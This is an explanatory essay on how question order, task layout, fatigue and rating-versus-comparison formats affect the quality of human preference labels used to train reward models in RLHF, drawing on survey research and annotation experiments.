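# How task structure and presentation order affect human preference labels

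## What preference labels are and how their quality is measured

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of large language models collect these labels by the tens of thousands and use them to train models to give answers that people like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model first learns to predict text, which alone does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which an untuned model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, followed by a jumble of dates and web metadata. A model trained with RLHF and related methods gives the name and the years in office, then stops. Nobody has a formula for the better answer, but most people can compare the two and pick one, and RLHF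 relies on that ability.

Annotators, the people who choose between responses, may be contractors, crowdworkers, or ordinary users who click on one of two answers. Their choices depend on the responses and also on working conditions, such as how the question is worded, what they saw a minute earlier, and how tired they are.

### From a prompt to a score

The usual process has five steps.

1. Someone supplies a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of theirs from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, and asked annotators to write others.
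2. A language model generates two responses to it.
3. An annotator reads both and chooses the better one. This single judgment is a comparison. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the stored record as a prompt, two responses and a label *z*, which is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is.
4. Developers train a reward model on many such records. It is typically a language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the score.
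5. Developers use the scores, either to train the language model or to select among its responses. In training, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In selection, often called best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time and extracted every pair from the ranking, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Other methods skip the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the example of Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the language model directly on the labels. These methods still need someone to compare the responses.

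Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A scores one point higher and 0.88 if A scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The reward margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

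Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula, which means minimising the average of −log σ(reward margin) over all comparisons. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. A label that contradicts a confident score therefore has a large effect on the model, whether or not the label was a mistake.

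*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) checked the probabilities implied by the score gaps of Anthropic's reward models by comparing those gaps with how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring response. For models trained only on helpfulness labels, the results matched the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident. Because the test uses the annotators' own choices, a reward model can pass it and still reproduce their mistakes.

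Developers now use other signals alongside human labels. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a software test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checkable tasks wherever possible but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check. For tasks without a check, developers increasingly use language models as annotators, according to Song (2026) in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, although Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human comparisons are also still used beyond chat. *HPSv3* (2025) gathered 1.17 million of them for image generation, and in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a reward model trained on human choices selects a plan for repairing damage that a software agent has done.

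### Measures of agreement

Most comparisons have no answer key, so label quality is usually measured by whether people give the same label. However, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methodology sections of most major RLHF papers.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two annotators. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. The second group had not taken the screening test the first group had passed, so higher agreement may not mean better annotators.

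Raw agreement has an obvious flaw. Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues found 63% raw agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on a two-way choice. With 50% agreement expected by chance, κ = (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, or about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

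Correcting for chance agreement matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early project in which researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses. Chance agreement there is 25%, so kappa is about 0.47. That is well above the 0.26 of the two-way case, though the raw agreement is lower.

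Chance agreement on a two-way choice depends on how often each annotator uses each label, so it need not be 50%. Suppose two annotators both choose the left-hand response 80% of the time, whatever it contains. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items by chance, so a raw agreement of 68% would give a kappa of zero.

Kappa in its basic form is for two annotators who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement:

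α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels would differ. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some don't judge every item. On a graded scale, it can treat a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" as smaller than one between "better" and "worse". For the balanced two-way example, alpha is 1 − 0.37/0.50 = 0.26, the same as kappa apart from a small correction for sample size.

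A project can also raise alpha by discarding difficult items before computing it, so it should report how many it discarded alongside the statistic. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences over text, images and other media, reports an alpha of 0.701. Its annotators were a small group of PhD students working from written criteria, and the project removed the 15% of samples on which they could not reach consensus.

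The fourth measure is self-agreement, which is how often an annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again, ideally after long enough to have forgotten it. When annotators disagree with each other, self-agreement can distinguish noisy labels from differing standards, which the other three measures can't do. If the annotators also contradict their own earlier answers, the labels are noisy, but if each annotator is consistent, they are probably applying different standards.

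None of these numbers is an error rate. It's tempting to read 63% agreement as "37% of the labels are wrong", and under simple assumptions that is too pessimistic. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, a common target, and each annotator hits it independently with probability p. Two annotators give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.755, so each annotator misses the target about a quarter of the time. But an annotator who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 66% of the time would also agree on about 63% of items, and the agreement rate doesn't show which of them is more accurate.

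These assumptions are strong. Comparisons vary in difficulty, and even careful annotators will disagree when two responses are nearly equal. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted choices less accurately when both responses had high scores, partly because such responses score close together. Agreement will therefore tend to be higher in projects that compare a strong model with a weak one than in projects that compare two samples from the same strong model. This makes agreement figures from different datasets hard to rank, and I would put little weight on a gap of a few points.

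### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether repeating a question gets the same answer, from the same person or another. Validity is whether the answer measures what it was meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Preference labels are usually meant to measure something like "more helpful and honest", but annotators can consistently judge something else, such as which response looks more thorough.

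This matters because the worked example assumes independence. Random label error, such as a slip of attention or a misclick, is unrelated to the content of the responses and lowers agreement. Systematic label error follows some feature of the responses or the task, and it raises agreement if all annotators share it.

A shared bias can raise agreement between annotators while making their labels less accurate. The same two annotators are each right 75.5% of the time and agree on 63% of items. If both instead choose the longer response on 40% of comparisons, and length is unrelated to quality there, they always agree on those comparisons and are right half the time. Total agreement rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.63, or about 78%, and kappa more than doubles, from 0.26 to 0.56. Accuracy falls by about ten points, to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.755, or about 65%.

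Annotators do share errors of this kind, judging responses by a property that is easy to see instead of one that takes effort to check. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which a single click would have exposed. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour assertive answers over factual ones, because they notice confidence at once but would have to look up the facts.

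The same caution applies when language models are the annotators. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 sampled prompts, while language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between humans and models was around 80% and reached 90.33% in one pairing, which *TaP* takes as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences. They may, but the higher agreement among models is no evidence that their labels are more accurate than the human ones, because models with similar training could easily share a bias toward a certain length or tone.

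Testing validity requires a standard from outside the group of annotators. For factual questions, somebody can look up the answer. Projects also mix in "golden questions", whose answers they have fixed in advance. *HPSv3* screened prospective annotators in a similar way. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs of images, and prospective annotators had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. This catches people who click at random, but it also selects for people who share the artists' taste, which improves validity only if the image generator is supposed to satisfy that taste.

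### Disagreement as information

There is no common target when people want different things. One reader may want a blunt answer and another a gentle one, or they may hold different values on a political or moral question, without either making an error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large effort to clean preference data with human and AI annotators, concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under structured protocols.

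Suppose 60% of a population firmly prefers response A and 40% firmly prefers B. Two people drawn at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.04. A kappa that low is usually taken to mean that the labels are nearly worthless, even though each one sincerely reports a stable preference.

The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish disagreement from error. A 60–40 split produces a score difference of about 0.4 whether annotators hold opposing, settled views or share one view and often make mistakes. Cai and Li find the same ambiguity in a model of chatbot users, some of whom are attentive while others click at random. A fully attentive user who prefers one system's answers in 60% of cases produces the same pattern of labels as a user who would always prefer them when attentive, but is attentive only a fifth of the time and otherwise clicks at random. Showing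 the same comparisons again would help distinguish the two users, since the attentive one should mostly repeat the earlier choices, but a company can hardly demand that of its customers.

How to handle real differences between annotators depends partly on whom the model is for. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values in general. Majority votes and filters for high agreement also determine whose preferences count, but less visibly, because they remove minority views along with careless labels. Keeping each annotator's label separately, with an anonymous identifier, at least lets researchers revisit that choice later.

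Both the "error" and the "difference in values" accounts assume that the annotator had a preference before being asked. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point to psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the result varies with how they are asked. An annotator who reverses a choice on seeing an item again may have been attentive both times but seen it alongside different items.

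The people who design the work have some influence over the labels they receive. They choose the task structure, which is what to ask on each screen and how to group the comparisons. They also choose the order of the comparisons and responses, and how long annotators work without a break. When every annotator gets the same layout and sequence, they are likely to share any error these choices cause, so high agreement does not rule it out.

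## What survey research found about order, context and length

Survey researchers have tested design choices of this kind since the 1940s, mostly with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, give each part a different version of the questionnaire, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, any difference larger than sampling noise comes from the design. Most of these experiments concern opinions on public questions rather than judgments of text, so although they are a good guide to which effects might appear in labelling, they don't reliably show how large those effects will be.

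### Question order

In 1948, interviewers asked a group of Americans whether the United States should let Communist news reporters in to report to their home countries, and 37% said yes. When another group was first asked whether Communist countries should let American reporters in, 73% said yes to the Communist reporters, according to Stark and colleagues (2020). The usual explanation is that people who had just claimed a right for their own side felt it would be unfair to refuse it to the other.

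Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many experiments on question order for their 1981 book on survey questions. The best known used two questions about abortion. The specific question described a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, and the general question described a married woman who wants no more children. Fewer people said yes to the general question when it came after the specific one. A later survey with a longer list of specific reasons found a similar pattern. In that survey, 60% agreed that abortion should be legal for any reason when that question came first, and 48% agreed when it followed the list.

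The same twelve-point shift in a comparison between two responses would turn a 60–40 majority for response A into a 52–48 majority for response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference would fall from about +0.4 to −0.1, and the reward model would learn the opposite ranking.

The same survey also asked about abortion at each month of pregnancy from one to six. Some respondents went through the months in ascending order and others in descending order. Support at every stage was lower in the ascending order. The differences at one and six months fit the idea that people judge a case against the ones they have just seen. The ascending group reached six months after considering easier cases, and the descending group reached one month after considering harder ones.

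Comparing averages can miss some order effects. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, examined effects that depend on how a person answered the earlier question. Suppose annotators who have just rejected a response for being too long become stricter about length on the next comparison, while those who accepted it become more lenient. The two shifts could cancel in the average even though many labels changed. To detect this, an analyst needs each annotator's previous label as well as the item's position.

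### Assimilation and contrast

Carry-over is the influence of earlier items on the judgment of a later one. It can pull the later judgment towards the earlier item (assimilation) or push it away (contrast). Some psychologists, including Schwarz and Bless (2007) in *Mental Construal Processes*, use "carry-over" for assimilation only. A theory of carry-over is of little use for designing labelling tasks unless it predicts when to expect each effect.

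The inclusion/exclusion model is meant to explain when context produces assimilation or contrast. In *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, Bless and Schwarz (2010) assume that an evaluation requires a mental picture of the thing being judged (the target) and another of a standard to compare it with. People form both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. Information that goes into the picture of the target produces assimilation, so thinking about a happy part of one's life raises satisfaction with life as a whole. Information that goes into the standard produces contrast, so people who have just watched a television show with very attractive actors find their own partners less attractive.

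The same information can therefore have opposite effects on different judgments. In an experiment from the early 1990s, the two psychologists had German students think of politicians involved in a scandal. The students then judged politicians in general to be less trustworthy, because that group includes the scandalous ones. They judged other individual politicians to be more trustworthy, because they looked good by comparison.

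According to the model, information has to pass three tests before people include it in the target:

- **Why did it come to mind?** People leave information out if they suspect that something irrelevant put it in their heads.
- **Does it represent the target?** Extreme or untypical cases tend to fail, as do cases on the other side of a clear category boundary.
- **Would using it break a rule of conversation?** One such rule is not to repeat yourself. People who have already approved of abortion for rape or danger to health may take the general question to be about the remaining reasons, which would explain the drop from 60% to 48%.

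Applied to labelling, the model suggests that an outstanding response will usually make the next one look worse by contrast, and a terrible one will usually make it look better. Assimilation is more likely when successive responses resemble each other and the annotator sees them as one set. The effect should grow with the amount and extremity of the earlier material. But Bless and Schwarz acknowledge that many variables can determine whether people include a piece of information, and this makes it easy to explain a result in either direction afterwards. To predict a result, a designer has to know how annotators will categorise the items, which is often unclear.

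Under the model, when contrast works by raising the annotator's standard, it should distort comparisons less than ratings, because the new standard applies to both responses. If an excellent earlier response lowers both ratings on the next screen by half a point on a 1 to 7 scale, the difference between them stays the same, and so should the annotator's choice. An earlier item can still affect comparisons by changing what annotators pay attention to. Someone who has just caught an invented citation may check citations more carefully on the next screen, which hurts only the response that contains a bad one.

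### Satisficing and questionnaire length

Attentive people show all the effects described so far, but people may also stop trying. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick brought the term "satisficing" into survey research to describe saving effort by giving a good enough answer instead of the best one a person could give. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) summarises his account, in which satisficing depends on the difficulty of the task and the respondent's ability and motivation. A long questionnaire could plausibly make the task harder and reduce motivation.

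Survey researchers look for signs of satisficing. Respondents may straight-line, which means picking the same option all the way down a grid of questions. They may also answer "don't know", write less in open text boxes, rush, or choose an option because of its position on the page. Some of these signs have obvious counterparts in labelling, such as a run of left-hand choices or one-word justifications. Others would be harder to see. If the software randomises the sides, an annotator who always picks the longer response will still produce a normal-looking mix of lefts and rights.

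Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, studied the effects of stated survey length and question position separately. They told people in Croatia that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and 75%, 65% and 62% started it, respectively. They also randomized the order of the question blocks, so the same question came early for some respondents and late for others. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that respondents skipped more questions near the end.

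Speed alone would be weak evidence of satisficing, since people also get faster with practice. Practice is a less likely explanation for skipped questions and uniform answers.

Even so, shortening a questionnaire doesn't necessarily improve the answers. In Austria in 2021, Hanson and colleagues compared the full European Social Survey, which took about 50 minutes, with a version that took about 35. Both groups completed the survey by themselves, on the web or on paper. Slightly more people responded to the shorter version, but data quality was broadly similar. This is surprising given how long a survey people say they will tolerate. Members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne that the ideal length was 10 to 15 minutes and the maximum was 20 to 28.

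The Croatian and Austrian results are compatible. Answers can get worse over a questionnaire even if shortening it by fifteen minutes makes no measurable difference, especially if much of the decline happens early. Splitting a long task can reduce participation. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single 30-minute survey got a higher response rate than the same survey in two 15-minute parts.

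### Repeated choices

The closest parallel to preference labelling in survey research is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two profiles that differ in several attributes. Annotators also repeat one task, whereas people answering a questionnaire move from topic to topic. Conjoint studies and labelling projects both need many choices from each person because every new participant costs money.

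In 2015, political scientists tested how many choices people could make before the quality of those choices fell. They paid 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1.25 each to pick their preferred president from each of 30 pairs of hypothetical candidates. Each worker saw candidates with a set number of attributes, between 4 and 20, which always included education and party. If workers became inattentive, those two attributes should have influenced their choices less and less.

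| | First task | Second task | Thirtieth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Effect of party | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Share of variation in choices that both explain | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

An effect of 0.263 means changing a candidate's party shifted the probability of choosing that candidate by about 26 percentage points, averaged over the other attributes. Most of the decline came between the first and second tasks, with almost none over the following 28. The same pattern appeared among 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel.

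This is good evidence that people didn't start clicking at random, but weaker evidence that they didn't take shortcuts. Someone who stops reading the table and votes for their own party will keep the effect of party high. The effects of the other attributes held up too, so a general switch to party voting is unlikely. In labelling, an annotator who always picks the longer response will also choose very predictably, so a steady effect of length wouldn't show that annotators were still paying attention.

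Transport researchers run similar studies, called stated-choice experiments, with options such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, measured how consistently people chose at each point in the sequence. For two options, their approach amounts to adding one number to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B at task t) = σ(αₜ × (V(A) − V(B)))

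V is the value of an option given its features, and αₜ, the scale, is how strongly those values affect choices at task t. The scale is 1 for the first task. If A is worth one point more than B, people choose A 73% of the time at a scale of 1, 62% at a scale of 0.5, and 50% at a scale of 0. Fatigue should lower the scale, and learning should raise it.

Hess and colleagues analysed five surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States, with 8 to 16 tasks per person. All five randomised the order of the tasks for each respondent, since a run of difficult choices at the end could otherwise look like fatigue. None showed a steady fall in scale, which would mean that choices were becoming noisier. In one sample of drivers in Atlanta, scale rose to 1.23 by the eighth and last task. Among Sydney commuters it reached 1.34 by the sixteenth, although that rise was not statistically significant.

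In one Danish sample of 1,725 people, respondents chose the left-hand option so often in the first task that their choices were easy to predict. This tendency weakened quickly, and the scale dropped from 1 to 0.35 between the first and second tasks. The drop made the sample look like an exception, but it didn't mean that attention had collapsed. Respondents were most consistent when they were paying the least attention to the content. A few practice items before the real ones would be a simple precaution.

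Much of the earlier worry about fatigue came from a 1994 paper by Daly and Mark Bradley, which found that the scale fell significantly over as many as sixteen choices. Hess and colleagues suggest that the survey's design may have been responsible. The survey drew nine alternatives for each person and presented pairs of them until it could infer a complete ranking, so the same alternatives kept coming back. The same thing happens when an annotator compares many responses to one prompt pair by pair, and boredom there may come more from the repetition than from the number of choices.

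Other stated-choice studies have conflicting results. Hess and colleagues cite one that found learning over the first nine tasks and fatigue afterwards, and another in which the last of sixteen tasks gave the most reliable answers. In an experiment with 96 tasks, consistency rose for a while and then fell. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that longer surveys produce worse answers, at least for a few dozen short and familiar choices. Answers probably do get worse beyond some number of choices, but that number will vary with the task.

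Respondents' priorities can change during a survey, as well as their consistency. In the Atlanta sample where the scale rose, people gave more weight to tolls and travel time as they went on, beyond what the rise in scale explained. Hess and colleagues suggest that they may have been learning what they preferred. If annotators do the same, their early and late labels will follow somewhat different standards even if nobody is tired.

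### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People can learn their true preferences only if they have some, and the political scientist Philip Converse doubted that they do on many survey questions. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If people were slowly changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that most of the others were answering more or less at random. He called their answers non-attitudes, since they had no real opinion and answered because an interviewer had asked.

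Critics replied that when a question is vague, even people with real opinions can seem to give unstable answers. The cause of the instability matters for labelling, because a better guideline can fix a vague question but can't give an annotator a preference between two nearly identical summaries.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar expected value, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. These reversals were systematic, because people paid more attention to the chance of winning when choosing and to the size of the prize when setting a price. Slovic and others took such reversals as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer.

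*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences to preference labels. The two problems need different tests, because non-attitudes add random label error, which should show up as low self-agreement, while constructed preferences may leave agreement high if all annotators see the same layout and order.

Checking whether a labeler gives the same answer twice is a weaker test for constructed preferences than it seems. Bless and Schwarz point out that people can repeat an answer without having stored an opinion, because the same context brings the same considerations to mind. Repeating a comparison in an identical setting would therefore make the preference look firmer than it is. Repeating it among different comparisons, with the positions of the two responses swapped, is more informative.

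Some researchers try to use this flexibility. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether designers can bring people's stated preferences closer to the formula the learning algorithm assumes. Their tasks involved sequences of decisions rather than text.

### How far annotators resemble survey respondents

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting preference labels is partly a form of survey research, because developers elicit people's judgments, filter them and combine them into one signal. They find that current practice falls short of that field's standards. Developers often fail to show that the labels measure the intended quality or to define the population that annotators are supposed to represent, and the ways they combine and interpret the answers have similar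 weaknesses.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also describe RLHF as a form of content moderation, since it determines what a model may say. This limits the comparison with surveys, because a pollster wants the respondent's own opinion, while a developer usually tells annotators in advance what counts as a good response. Clear instructions should reduce non-attitudes and give annotators a standard that depends less on the previous item. They also make agreement harder to interpret, because two annotators may agree only because they read the same guideline.

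Annotators can see both responses, so they don't need to search their memories for an opinion, as survey respondents asked about foreign reporters do. But the responses may run to several hundred words and contain claims that take time to check, whereas a conjoint table has only a few words in each cell. Krosnick argues that harder tasks encourage satisficing, and the political scientists who ran the candidate experiment warned that fatigue might come sooner with more complex material. Their limit of 30 tasks therefore can't be assumed safe for comparing long answers.

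Pay could make annotators more or less careful than survey respondents. Annotators who expect their work to be checked and want more of it have a stronger reason to be careful than someone filling in a survey once for $1.25, but those paid per comparison earn more by working faster.

The largest difference is volume. An annotator who completes 3,000 comparisons has made a hundred times as many choices as anyone in the candidate experiment. The learning that transport researchers saw over 8 to 16 tasks would be over within the first day, and their data don't cover weeks of the same work. Order effects do occur in text annotation, but Lambert lists the effects of repetitive labelling and of the interface on annotators' preferences among the open questions of RLHF.

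## What to ask on one screen

A designer first decides what the annotator does on a single screen. The annotator might compare two responses, or rate one response at a time, for example from 1 to 7. The designer can also put several questions on the same screen, such as which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether either contains a false claim.

When a prompt has many responses, rating each one takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Five responses take five ratings but form ten pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, bought both kinds of label from a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They spent $150 on 24,600 ratings and $600 on 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents each. Comparisons cost more partly because they ran each one once with the responses in each order. Human costs won't follow the same ratio, because a person who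 has just read a response can compare it with another without starting again. Ranking several responses to one prompt saves even more reading.

A rating also records whether a response is good, which a comparison doesn't. An annotator who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both useless. But ratings depend on how each person uses the scale, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 7. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the annotator judges both responses by the same standard.

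People tend to exaggerate small differences between options they see together, which psychologists call "distinction bias." Chatbot users normally see one answer, so an annotator comparing two responses side by side may clearly prefer one even if users would find them equally good.

### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students both rate and compare the same responses. The study used 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness, each with a conversation and two possible responses. Two students labelled each item. They rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two, with "no preference" as an option. Dsouza and Kovatchev then turned each pair of ratings into a preference for the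 higher-rated response.

| | Two annotators, both rating | Two annotators, both comparing | One annotator, rating against comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, one label was a preference and the other was a tie. Weighted kappa counts a reversal as a larger disagreement than a preference paired with a tie.

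The first two columns give little support to the assumption, common among developers, that people compare responses more reliably than they rate them. The participants were students with an hour's training and deliberately vague instructions about "quality", so the result may not hold for other people or clearer instructions.

When the format changed, annotators reversed their preference on 12% of items and moved into or out of a tie on another 28%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure related but different things. They may be right, but no annotator did the same task twice, so we don't know whether people would reverse as many choices simply by answering again.

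Annotators also disagreed sharply on mostly different items in the two formats, with an overlap between the two sets of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as evidence that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But with only two annotators per item, chance strongly affects which items look difficult, so repeating the same format might also have produced a low overlap.

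Bansal and colleagues found a larger mismatch. On 500 pairs of responses, preferences derived from human ratings differed from human comparisons 58% of the time. The figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 59.4%. Both figures include every case in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so they are not reversal rates. Tied ratings were probably common, because about 80% of the responses scored above 4 out of 7 and human annotators gave many of them a perfect score. The equivalent figure in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment is 40%, and fewer than a third of those mismatches were reversals.

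Some of the mismatch seems to come from what annotators pay attention to. Bansal and colleagues found that people rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing responses. One plausible reason is that two responses side by side can contradict each other, which alerts the annotator to a factual question they could miss when reading a single confident response.

The choice of format can also affect which model looks better in an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of several responses. People then evaluated the selected responses against those of a reference model. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the original language model, and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When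 people gave ratings, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4 points and the ratings-trained model's was 5. That one-point difference is too small to show that the ratings-trained model does better when people give ratings, but the comparison-trained model no longer had a clear lead. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could therefore overestimate the improvement.

Designers of comparison screens must also decide whether to allow ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had no preference in 20% of cases. The standard training loss can't use ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped them. Without a tie button, every screen produces a usable label, but annotators with no preference have to pick a response anyway.

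### Several questions at once

Answering extra questions adds little work once an annotator has read the responses. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators about 12 qualities of each response, including toxicity and invented facts. The best experiments on combining questions come from text classification, where annotators decide whether a single text belongs to a category. These experiments can show that screen design changes labels, but the size of the change may differ for preferences between long responses.

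*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of asking about hate speech and offensive language in tweets. According to the summary in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), annotators labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech when both categories were on one screen. When each category had its own screen, they labelled 46.6% as hate speech if that category came first and 39.3% if it came second.

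This looks like an order effect of about seven points, but the order may not be the only cause. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a set of slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which the first answer determined whether annotators saw the second question. When hate speech came first, annotators saw the question on offensive language only if they answered no. When offensive language came first, they saw the question on hate speech only if they answered yes.

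Annotators in a hurry could skip a screen by saying yes to hate speech in the first version, or no to offensive language in the second. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents do give false answers to shorten a questionnaire. Doing the same here would raise the hate speech rate in the first version and lower it in the second, which matches the data. In the second version, annotators also couldn't label a tweet as hateful but not offensive.

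Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which annotators answered both questions about every tweet. They chose 3,000 tweets from an existing collection of 25,000, deliberately including some on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdwork platform Prolific, gave them all the same definitions and examples, and randomly assigned each person to one of five designs. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each design, which produced 44,900 usable annotations.

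The researchers trained separate classifiers on each design's labels for 2,250 tweets, using BERT, a small language model often adapted for such tasks. The last two columns show the classifiers' balanced accuracy in predicting labels from all five designs on the other 750 tweets, averaged over ten training runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it.

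| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
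| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suggest three reasons. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although the instructions allowed both. The hate speech button always came first, which may have affected their choices. Annotators may also have concentrated on telling the categories apart because they saw them together, as distinction bias would predict. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they regret not including a version with the buttons reversed. They suspect that the single screen is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. In their study it took up to 50 screens per person, and the other designs took up to 100.

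Question order had less effect than in the earlier experiment. In designs B and C, annotators answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, and the hate speech rates differed by 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant difference (t = 5.93), but a simple test on the published rates gives a t of about 2, so even this small effect is uncertain. The two experiments used different annotators and tweets, but the drop from about seven points to 1.4 suggests the skipped questions caused much of the original gap. Annotators in a preference task would have the same reason to answer no if they were asked "is either response harmful?" and saw more questions only after a yes.

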